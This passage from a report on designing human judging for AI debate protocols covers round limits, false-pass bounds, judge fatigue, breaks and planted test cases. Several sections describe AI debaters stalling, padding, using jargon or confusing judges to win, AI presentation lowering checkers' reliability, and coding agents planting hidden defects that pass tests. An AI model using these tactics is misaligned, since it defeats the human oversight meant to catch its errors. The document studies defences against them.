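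Interim summaries, in which lawyers sum up at intervals during a trial, look better suited to long cases than any of these. However, they are not among the eight techniques in the review, so they lack the experimental support it gives for notes and early instructions. In a debate, each summary would also be another partisan speech to read, and the last one might carry too much weight. A designer could test summaries by giving them to half of the judges in long cases, with the two sides in random order, and comparing accuracy and reading time with the other half.

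## Calculating how many rounds to allow

Every further round adds to a judge's work, as do notes, questions and summaries, so a designer needs a way to tell when another round is no longer worth the effort. For debates and consultancies in ordinary language, the designer can estimate how much work a round requires and compare it with how much the judge learns. If the protocol consists of separate checks, the designer can also use the judge's error rate to calculate how many checks a claim should have to pass.

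### Putting a price on a round

Michael and colleagues scored judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Doubling p raises the score by one bit, and each extra round lowers it by 0.05 bits. Another round is therefore worth taking only if the judge can expect it to add more than 0.05 bits to log₂(p). To break even, p must grow by a factor of 2^0.05, or about 1.035, so a credence of 0.80 must rise to about 0.828.

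The judge doesn't know which answer is true, so the expected score has to account for both possibilities. If the judge's credences are accurate, the expected score at credence p, before the penalty, is p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). At 0.80 this is −0.722. If another round has a two-thirds chance of raising the credence to 0.90 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.60, the expected score rises to −0.636, a gain of 0.086 bits, and the judge should continue. If the round is equally likely to raise or lower the credence by 0.10, the gain is only 0.047 bits and the judge should stop.

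Michael and colleagues' example of a judge who gains by going from 90 to 92 per cent holds for the expected score, which rises by 0.067 bits. The score for the credence in the true answer alone rises by only 0.032 bits. They also treat the rise as certain, but a judge who knew that their credence would reach 92 per cent should enter 92 per cent straight away.

Requiring an average gain of at least 0.05 bits per round also limits the number of rounds. A judge who starts undecided can gain at most one bit, which justifies at most 20 rounds. For a judge who is 95 per cent confident, complete certainty would add 0.29 bits, enough to justify five more rounds. Above about 99.4 per cent confidence, even a round that settled the question would add too little to be worthwhile.

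### Why the average gain is not enough

Judges in the same study gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debate and 0.01 in human consultancy. The average gain was therefore nearly twice the per-round penalty in debate, but only a fifth of it in consultancy.

We can't tell from these averages whether the next round is worth taking. Three rounds that add 0.20, 0.06 and 0.01 bits average 0.09, but the third adds only a fifth of what would justify it. If the gains are 0.00, 0.03 and 0.24, the average is the same, but a judge who stops after two rounds misses 0.24 of the 0.27 bits available. The judges also chose when to stop, so the late rounds came mostly from cases they found hard.

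Later rounds seem to add less in debates among AI models. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of three models debated 50 difficult science questions. Accuracy rose mostly between the first and fourth rounds, and little after that. Four rounds may be too many or too few for a human judge, because a round's value depends on who is judging. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds were more useful to a weaker AI judge.

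The penalty of 0.05 bits doesn't depend on how long a round takes or how much harm a wrong verdict does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes both. If an answer is accepted immediately, the expected loss is the probability of an error times the damage it does. If the answer is reviewed first, the expected loss is the reviewer's time plus the expected damage from any remaining errors. Suppose another round would lower the probability of a wrong verdict from 10 to 6 per cent. If a wrong verdict does damage equal to 200 minutes of work, the round prevents an average loss of eight minutes, so it is worth holding if it takes less than eight minutes. If the damage is only 50 minutes, the round must take less than two.

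*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models repeated checking with a separate cost for each round, so a designer could assign a higher cost to the sixth round than to the second if judges read more slowly by then.

### From a single check to a verdict

Assigning a penalty to each round doesn't limit how often the judge accepts a false claim. Zhang and colleagues calculate such a limit for protocols like the review of the conference schedule, in which the judge accepts a claim only after it has passed enough separate checks. They use two numbers for each check. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. Execution reliability, c, is the lowest probability that the judge carries out the check correctly.

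The judge catches a false claim if the check exposes the fault and the judge executes it correctly, which happens with a probability of at least c(1 − q). The calculation assumes the worst about everything else, so that any mistake by the judge lets the false claim through. The probability that a false claim passes a check done by a fallible person is therefore at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues call this the implemented false-pass bound. With q = 0.20 and c = 0.985, the bound is 1 − 0.985 × 0.80 = 0.212. If the judge's reliability, c, falls to 0.80, the bound rises to 0.36 with the same check.

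For a review of n checks, two products give the limits on error:

R = [1 − c₁(1 − q)] × [1 − c₂(1 − q)] × … × [1 − cₙ(1 − q)]

C = a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ

R is the highest probability that a false claim passes all n checks. C is the lowest probability that a true claim passes them all, where aᵢ is the probability that an honest AI answers the i-th question adequately. Both products shrink as the review gets longer. A small R means few false claims get through, but a small C means the judge may reject many true ones.

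Multiplying in this way doesn't require the rounds to be independent, as long as each bound holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. This condition is easy to violate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models detection as independent across rounds, so a reviewer who catches half of all errors in each round catches 87.5 per cent in three. But a reviewer who misses an error because of a gap in their knowledge will probably miss it every time, so the real figure could stay close to 50 per cent.

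To decide when the judge can accept a claim, Zhang and colleagues give each review an evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the value by that check's implemented false-pass bound, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The judge accepts once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. With δ = 0.10, the threshold is 10. A pass with a bound of 0.212 raises the value to 4.7, and a second pass of nearly the same strength raises it to 22, so the judge accepts after two passes.

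A gambler who starts with one pound and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten pounds. The rule works for the same reason, because the evidence value behaves like the gambler's money when the claim is false. The calculation doesn't include how plausible the claim was at the start, so a value of 22 doesn't mean the claim is 22 times as likely to be true as false.

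### Which review lengths meet both targets

Let γ be the highest tolerable probability of rejecting a true claim. The effective region is the set of lengths n at which R is at most δ and C is at least 1 − γ. A length outside this region may still work in practice, but the bounds don't guarantee that it will.

In the main example by Zhang and colleagues, q = 0.20, δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.20. The AI always answers adequately. The judge performs the first check correctly with probability 0.985, which falls by 0.001 in each later round, and can carry out at most 14 rounds. One check is too few because R is 0.212. After two checks, R is 0.045 and C is 0.969, so both targets are met. They remain so through round 11, where C is 0.801. A twelfth check would lower C to 0.780, so the effective region runs from 2 to 11 rounds.

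The second row of the table shows this example. The other rows use the same formulas and targets with different values of c and q.

| q | c | Passes needed to accept | Most checks before C falls below 0.80 | Effective region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.985 in every round | 2 | 14 | 2 to 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.985, falling by 0.001 a round | 2 | 11 | 2 to 11 |
| 0.20 | 0.985, falling by 0.01 a round | 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
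| 0.95 | 0.985 in every round | 46 | 14 | None |

When the judge's reliability falls ten times as fast, the longest workable review drops from 11 rounds to 5, but the shortest remains 2. A judge who follows the acceptance rule would stop after two passes in each of the first three rows, before tiredness matters. Clarification rounds change this somewhat, because they provide no evidence but delay the remaining checks.

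With q = 0.95, each check exposes one false claim in twenty, and the judge needs 46 passes to accept. By then C has fallen to about 0.50, so the judge might reject half of all true claims. A longer review would lower C further. Rest could solve the problem only if it reduced the judge's mistakes from one in 67 checks to about one in 207 or fewer. Improving the checks is much more promising. If they exposed about 15 per cent of false claims instead of 5, fourteen passes would be enough and C would be 0.81.

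The conference schedule has this problem. Zhang and colleagues consider ten sessions with 100 requirements, so a random draw may have only a 1% chance of finding a conflict. With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.9, the organizer needs 332 consecutive passes but has a limit of 20 rounds.

Organizers will also want to ask about entries that look suspicious, rather than only random ones. Zhang and colleagues allow this if some of the checks remain random and the AI can't tell which ones. The guarantee is based only on the random checks, because nobody knows how often the other questions expose a conflict. If one check in five is random, the number of passes rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less work, but the organizer's mistakes would then need a separate analysis.

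### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Judges often have a fixed amount of time for a case, so a longer review leaves less for each check. Zhang and colleagues represent this with a total effort budget E, which the judge divides equally among n checks. The reliability of check i is then:

cᵢ = f(E/n, ξ) · exp(−ℓᵢ / r(ξ))

The function f rises with the effort spent on the check and with ξ (xi), the judge's expertise and tools. The load ℓᵢ measures how much the judge has to read and keep in mind. A heavier load lowers reliability, but less for an expert, because r also rises with expertise.

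In this model, a longer review harms true claims because they face more checks and the judge does each one less carefully. In Zhang and colleagues' example, with an effort budget of 20 units, the first check is 96.5 per cent reliable in a two-check review and 95.0 per cent reliable in a four-check one. Reviews of 2 to 4 checks meet both targets with this budget, and reviews of 2 to 10 checks meet them with 180 units. The extra effort doesn't lower the minimum, because two checks were already both needed and enough to keep false claims out.

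The units of effort are not minutes, and Zhang and colleagues chose the curve for illustration. Still, the model shows why a designer can't estimate c in a two-round pilot and then use that value for ten rounds in the same half hour.

### Five small checks or one large one

If every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail, one thorough check might be better than several partial ones. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches using an AI's claim that multiplying two 20 × 20 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The judge has 120 units of effort and wants δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10.

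The judge could multiply A and B in full and compare the result with the AI's table. A correct multiplication would expose any error, so q = 0. But the work is demanding, and under the model, the judge has a 93.8 per cent chance of doing it correctly. The bound on accepting a false claim is therefore 6.2 per cent, which misses the target.

The judge can instead use a test that Freivalds published in 1977, which involves far less arithmetic than the full multiplication. The judge picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by the list, then A by the result, and checks whether multiplying the AI's table by the same list gives the same answer. If the table is wrong, the test exposes the error at least half the time, so q = 0.5.

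| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Five is the only number of quick tests that keeps both kinds of error within acceptable limits. With four, a false claim could still pass 6.5 per cent of the time, and with six, the chance of accepting a true claim falls below 90 per cent. A judge using five tests accepts slightly fewer true claims than one doing the full multiplication, so splitting the work reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

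The result depends on the assumed loads. If the full multiplication had half the load, its bounds would be 3.4 and 96.6 per cent, which would meet both targets with one check instead of five. To justify splitting a case, a designer would have to show that people find the parts much easier than the whole, and can't do that by counting arithmetic operations or words.

### When one failed check ends the review

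Rejecting a claim at the first failed check screens out false claims, but each added check also rejects more true ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. If several such experts check the same output in turn and their mistakes are independent, four required approvals are enough to keep wrong outputs from being accepted more than 10 per cent of the time (0.56⁴ = 0.098). However, correct outputs are then accepted only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

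With the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, a judge can still accept a claim after it fails a check. The judge keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each check, the judge multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result if the output is correct, divided by its probability if the output is wrong. With the experts' rates, an approval multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.56, or 1.61, and an objection multiplies it by 0.10/0.44, or 0.23. For δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.20, the judge accepts the output when the ratio reaches 8 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 0.22.

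An output without objections now needs five approvals, and one with a single objection needs eight. Two objections among the first five checks lead to rejection. By exact calculation, this rule accepts 89 per cent of correct outputs and 9 per cent of wrong ones, so it meets both targets. But a correct output takes 6.7 checks on average instead of 3.4.

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) used Wald's test to decide when three AI models had debated long enough. After each round, another model scored how far they agreed. On school mathematics problems, the debates stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for five-round debates. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the agreement score was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Nearly every debate therefore continued to the limit of eight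 rounds, at about twice the cost of a five-round debate and with no real gain in accuracy. A designer can use such a stopping rule to detect that a score is useless, but not to improve the score.

Wald's test requires the actual rates of approval and objection, and an AI can change these through the kind of errors it makes. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55 per cent of the largest planted errors but 29 per cent of the smallest. If every error were small, requiring four approvals in a row would let through 25 per cent of wrong outputs instead of 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' stricter rule avoids this problem only if the designer has bounds that hold for the AI errors that are hardest to catch.

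### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured c for people reviewing AI arguments. Zhang and colleagues assume both the values in their examples and the rate at which those values fall. A designer can estimate c by testing judges on planted errors, but the formulas require a lower limit, not the average from such a test.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an average catch rate can mislead. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the tests supplied with the task, so people had to find the defect by reading the code or running their own tests. They fixed 28 of 71 defects (39 per cent), but the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Since people chose their own checks, these rates correspond to c(1 − q), not to c alone. If every round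 caught 39 per cent of the remaining false claims, five rounds would bring false acceptance below 10 per cent, whereas at 8 per cent it would take 28 rounds.

People's success also depended on the previous task. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that reliability can drop within one task, much faster than the steady decline in the examples. Judges may not notice the drop, since people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

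The value of c must also hold however the AI presents its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five ways of presenting AI answers to difficult exam problems, with 25 people in each group. Half of the answers were wrong. Their results imply that people accepted about 53 per cent of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 58 per cent of those shown with an argument in their favour, and 47 per cent of those shown with arguments on both sides. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, these differences could be due to chance. Even so, an AI that learns which presentation people find hardest to check could lower c without lying, and Zhang and colleagues require a bound that holds even then.

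In free-form debate, q is unknown. The organizer knows the chance of drawing a faulty requirement because requirements are drawn at random from a complete list, but debaters choose what to write, and no list shows how many faults they could have raised. A skilled opponent might expose most false claims in the first round. But an opponent who misses a fault then will probably miss it again in the second, so the second round adds much less evidence than the first.

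In simulations with AI models in both roles, acceptance can stop being evidence that an answer is right when the checks are too hard for the checker. Zhang and colleagues report that on difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers and 67 per cent of its right ones without any revision. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and only 25 per cent of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a companion paper, interprets this kind of collapse as a sign that the effective region is empty. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, because c and q can't be determined from the acceptance rates. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to the same harder questions, it accepted 37 per cent of the wrong ones and 74 per cent of the right ones, so acceptance was informative again.

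For a free-form debate, a designer can work backwards to find how good each round would have to be. Suppose a three-round debate worked as a series of pass-or-fail checks with δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.20. If every round were equally good, each would have to expose at least 54 per cent of the remaining false claims while wrongly rejecting no more than about 7 per cent of the remaining true ones. Trials with known answers can show whether judges come close to these rates.

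## Running and monitoring a session

Before running such trials, a designer must decide how the judge will work. The table gives starting rules for short debates between two AIs, in the order the judge meets them. "Direct" support comes from experiments in which people judged debates, and "borrowed" support from other kinds of work. A "reasoned" rule rests on an untested argument.

| Step | Starting rule | Support |
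|---|---|---|
| Cap the words | 100 to 150 words per debater per turn | Direct but weak: people judged well at this length, and about as well with longer turns |
| Set the rounds | At least two, at most four | Minimum: direct, from the errors of judges who stopped early. Maximum: reasoned |
| Delay hasty verdicts | One more round after the judge changes sides | Direct evidence of the problem, but the remedy is reasoned |
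| Schedule breaks | A pause after every second case | Borrowed from vigilance experiments and baggage screening |
| Limit the cases | No more than about 20 a day | Borrowed from telephone nursing |
| Allow "undecided" | The case goes to another judge | Reasoned |

Michael and colleagues suggested the two-round minimum and the extra round after a change of sides because some of their judges had stopped too early. A judge who changes sides in the fourth round has no rounds left, so they return the case as undecided.

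Zhang and colleagues reject a claim by default when the rounds run out. That suits a conference schedule, which the organizer can send back. A debate between two answers has no such default, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. Suppose a judge gets 90 per cent of 80 clear cases right and 60 per cent of 20 unclear ones, which is 84 per cent overall. If the judge marks the unclear cases as undecided, 90 per cent of the remaining verdicts are right, and a second judge can concentrate on the other 20. This works only if judges can tell which cases are unclear to them.

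### How interpreters share the work

Court interpreters also follow a dispute closely for hours, and their mistakes can change its outcome. In simultaneous interpreting they translate while the speaker is talking, and in consecutive interpreting they wait for pauses. NAJIT (2026), the American association of court interpreters, wants courts to assign at least two interpreters whenever continuous work may last more than 30 minutes for simultaneous interpreting or 60 minutes for consecutive. It suggests they swap every 15 to 20 minutes. AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, generally bars interpreters from working alone in a simultaneous booth. These are professional standards rather than laws, and American courts follow them unevenly.

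The evidence for a 30-minute limit is weaker than the rules suggest. *Prolonged turns in interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac, 1998), a pilot study, concluded that interpreters who work for longer than about 30 minutes risk a decline in quality. According to NAJIT's *Team Interpreting is a Matter of Due Process*, the study recommended that interpreters work alone for no more than about 40 minutes on a single speech and take turns of roughly 30 minutes in all-day meetings. The same article puts the onset of mental fatigue between 45 minutes and two hours, depending on the speaker, the subject and the acoustics. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a researcher who had studied interpreters for 40 minutes at a time said that there was no real long-term study of sustained load.

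*Team Interpreting BenchCard*, a short guide for courts, warns that interpreters' accuracy drops significantly after 30 minutes, often without the interpreter realising how quickly errors are rising. According to NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality*, an interpreter may carry on for another half hour before noticing the decline. Both sources offer advice for practitioners rather than experimental results, but they are a good reason to schedule a judge's breaks instead of waiting for the judge to ask.

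Judges probably need relief less often than interpreters, because they can stop and reread a sentence. Working at a screen might cancel some of that advantage. In a controlled experiment, Moser-Mercer (*Remote interpreting*, 2003) found that interpreters tired faster when they worked remotely, and that the quality of their work also declined faster.

### Why baggage screeners stop after 20 minutes

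Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), airport staff who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe the 20-minute limit as still in force and report that it did not come from research on X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance research.

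*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found little evidence that baggage screeners need the 20-minute limit. Professional screeners checked simulated baggage for an hour, and their performance did not fall, whether or not they took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks did reduce distress.

The 2023 study took place at a working airport over four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20 minutes. The X-ray system sometimes added a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, so the researchers knew how many of these threats each person should have found. Both groups found about 86 per cent of them. In the group with long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were going through images quickly, which was the case for 15 per cent of the images.

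Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. Their data are less informative about a full hour, because the long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired. They ended 129 of 1,170 sessions for their own reasons, so the data for later minutes exclude some of the times when screeners were tiring.

An earlier airport study they cite also found that pace matters. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30. It stayed level among those who worked more slowly. Judges who have to work quickly may therefore need shorter sittings than those who can set their own pace.

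### A break, a new judge or a second opinion

A designer can give a tired judge a break, hand the case to a fresh judge, or have several judges read the whole case and vote. The table compares the reading each option requires in a six-round case where the first judge tires after the fourth round.

| Arrangement | Rounds read in total | Verdicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge takes a break | 6 | 1 | The judge may forget the early rounds |
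| A fresh judge takes over and catches up | 10 | 1 | The first judge's understanding is lost |
| Two judges read everything separately | 12 | 2 | Both may tire at the same point |

Handing a session over to a new judge requires almost as much reading as getting a second full opinion, so it rarely makes sense if the first judge can finish after a rest. It is worthwhile when that judge has to leave or is too confused to continue.

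Interpreters avoid having to catch up after a rest because the resting partner keeps following the proceedings and can take over at once. NAJIT considers this better than breaks, which it thinks are often impractical or insufficient, though it represents interpreters, who get more work when courts hire teams. Breaks are easier to fit into a written debate than a court hearing because the debate can pause while someone rests. Breaks can also be flexible. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice screeners did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks, or breaks whenever they liked.

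Voting has the most direct support, because pooling separate verdicts made debate judgements more accurate. The judges should vote before they talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI models discuss a debate, models in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. People may behave differently, but collecting the votes first takes no extra work.

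For most work, then, a designer can rely on breaks between cases and save the second judge for undecided cases and those where a mistake would be serious.

### Summaries written by an AI

An AI summary would let a new judge catch up in a minute, but it could also pass on an error and omit the text that would expose it. Suppose a judge takes over the holiday debate with a summary that includes Alice's claim that the passport will not arrive in time but leaves out Bob's reply about the two-week service. The new judge will rule for Alaska, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

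Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations written by language models made people more efficient but led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong. Summaries, like explanations, can also tempt judges to skip the evidence. The risk is greater if the model that writes the summary also took part in the debate or has the same blind spots as a debater.

A summary would be safer if every sentence linked to the passage it covers and each debater could add a brief correction. The new judge should also read the full exchange on the disputed point. The first judge's notes can help, but the new judge should enter a credence before seeing the first judge's. These precautions are based on reasoning rather than experiments, but a designer can test them on debates with known answers by deleting one decisive reply from the summary and counting how many judges notice.

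### Planting cases with known answers

Airports add fake threats to real baggage partly to measure how well screeners work. A designer can measure how well a judge works in the same way, by mixing debates with known answers into the judge's normal caseload.

Assessing one person takes many such cases. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. A score with consequences for the individual should ideally reach 0.9, which took 481 images on average.

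A judge who gets two planted cases every morning would need 50 mornings to reach 100 cases. The number needed for debates may differ, because it depends on how much judges vary. A designer will probably learn whether the group gets worse over a morning long before learning who the best judges are.

Planted cases also lose their value if they are too easy. Over the four years, the screeners' average hit rate rose above 90 per cent, either because they improved or because they learned to recognise the images. Most screeners then scored near the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart, and reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images instead of 93. A designer should therefore replace planted debates that nearly everyone gets right.

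Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the scores did reflect real skill. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent) than of the planted images, so planted cases are better for detecting change than for estimating how many real errors get through. The same AIs should produce the planted and real debates, on the same kinds of question and without any indication of which are tests, so that the two are as similar as possible.

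In a consultancy, the adviser should be right in some planted cases and wrong in others. If it is always wrong, a judge who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Telling judges their result right after a planted case may keep them alert, but it also reveals that the other cases are real. Waiting until the end of the week to give feedback avoids this.

A computer should place the planted cases at random, so that errors on a run of hard cases late in the morning aren't mistaken for tiredness. To measure the effect of the number of rounds, the designer can end debates with known answers after a random number of rounds, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and record the judges' confidence as well as their accuracy. If, for example, judges are right 84 per cent of the time after two rounds and after six, but their average confidence rises from 85 to 93 per cent, the extra rounds have made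 them overconfident without making them more accurate.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose a designer wants to know whether accuracy falls from 84 per cent in early cases to 74 per cent in late ones. The usual standard is a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. Such a test reports a difference by mistake in 5 per cent of studies where none exists, and finds a real ten-point fall in 80 per cent of studies. The number of judgements needed in each group is:

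n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.84, p₂ is 0.74, and p̄ is their average, 0.79. The two terms in the brackets come to 1.129 and 0.481, so n = 1.610² / 0.10², or about 260 judgements in each group and 520 in total. Smaller declines take far more data to detect. For a fall from 88 to 84 per cent, the designer would need about 1,180 per group.

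The formula assumes independent judgements. If ten judges hear 26 early cases each and ten other judges hear 26 late ones each, one unusually good judge affects 26 results. The required number of judgements is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per judge and r is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. With m = 26 and r = 0.05, the factor is 2.25, so each group needs 585 judgements, or about 23 judges.

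Having every judge hear both early and late cases avoids most of this problem, because a good judge then raises the figures for both. The designer also needs many different debates, because if 260 people judge the same debate, the result may apply only to that debate.

### Signs that a judge is flagging

Planted cases give results slowly, so a designer will also want to watch how judges behave from day to day, though changes in behavior are easy to misread. In the 2023 airport study, screeners worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, whatever the workload, but their detection fell only when the workload was high.

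| Sign | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads faster late in the morning | Practice, or rounds that repeat earlier points | Compare accuracy on early and late planted cases |
| The judge asks fewer questions | Clearer debates | Give a fresh judge the same debates |
| Credence stops moving after the first round | Openings that settled the question, or anchoring | Swap the speaking order for some judges |
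| More cases come back undecided | Harder cases | Look at the same judge's rate on randomly ordered cases |
| Accuracy on planted cases falls | Harder planted cases late in the day | Randomise their positions |
| Confidence stays high while accuracy falls | Debaters who have become more persuasive | Have rested judges read the same debates |

Changes over several months need the same care. Screeners in the airport study gradually slowed down and sent more bags for a manual search. The control group showed the same trend, so the researchers attributed it to seasonal changes in baggage.

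Very fast reading is the easiest sign to act on. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time for every turn and excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute. In a live session, that speed would justify giving the case to a second judge. For less extreme changes, a designer should compare each judge's work with that judge's own earlier work. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as workload, time on task, date and time of day combined.

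### When an AI gains from delay

A debater that expects to lose has a reason to wear the judge out. If it would win 20 per cent of such cases before an alert judge and 35 per cent before a tired one, prolonging a case until the judge tires raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points and lowers the honest debater's chance by the same amount.

Michael and colleagues didn't apply their penalty for extra rounds to the debaters, because a debater who expected to lose might have made a worse argument to finish sooner. The losing side can therefore stall, although the judge's penalty limits how long.

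The designer can keep a debater from prolonging the case on its own by letting only the judge ask for another round and by setting a maximum number of rounds. The debater could still save a weak claim for the last round, when nobody can answer it. Liu and colleagues prevented this in their debates by allowing no new evidence in the rebuttals.

An "undecided" verdict can also reward stalling. In the scoring that Michael and colleagues used, a debater receives log₂ of the judge's final credence in its answer. A debater that would otherwise end at 20 per cent, scoring −2.3, can score −1 by confusing the judge enough to end at 50 per cent. Neither debater should therefore receive a score for an undecided case until another judge has decided it. The losing debater then gains from stalling only if it can confuse the second judge too.

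A debater can make a case more tiring to judge without adding a round. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues estimated that padding an argument moved verdicts 11.1 percentage points towards the side that did it, and that jargon moved them 7.2 points, though neither result was statistically significant alone. Equal word limits prevent padding. If a debater uses jargon, the judge could ask for a plainer version, which the debater has to fit into its next turn, leaving less room for new arguments.

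### One judge's morning

This schedule applies the rules to eight debates of two to four rounds each:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:24 | Cases 1 and 2 |
| 9:24–9:30 | Short break |
| 9:30–9:54 | Cases 3 and 4 |
| 9:54–10:15 | Long break |
| 10:15–10:39 | Cases 5 and 6 |
| 10:39–10:45 | Short break |
| 10:45–11:09 | Cases 7 and 8 |
| 11:09–11:30 | Time for overruns and notes, with no new cases |

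The cases come in random order. One of the first four and one of the last four are planted, and the judge doesn't know which. The schedule depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|
| A case takes up to 12 minutes | Direct but extended: judges in the Khan study took about nine minutes for three rounds |
| A judge can work for 24 minutes without a break | Borrowed from vigilance experiments and baggage screeners |
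| Six minutes is enough for a short break | Borrowed from the experiment with novice screeners |
| Eight cases in a morning are manageable | Borrowed from the nurses, who handled about 26 calls before the end of a shift |
| Two planted cases are worth the time they take | Reasoned |

The planted cases take up a quarter of the judge's morning, but the designer can learn from them fairly soon whether accuracy drops in the second half. Ten judges working this schedule would complete 260 early and 260 late planted cases in 26 mornings. If accuracy is ten points lower in the second half, the designer could drop the last two cases on randomly chosen mornings and lengthen the breaks on others to see which helps more.

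If both halves come out at 84 per cent, the designer could add a ninth case. It would be too early to add eight more, because with this much data the 95 per cent confidence interval still includes a fall of about six percentage points.
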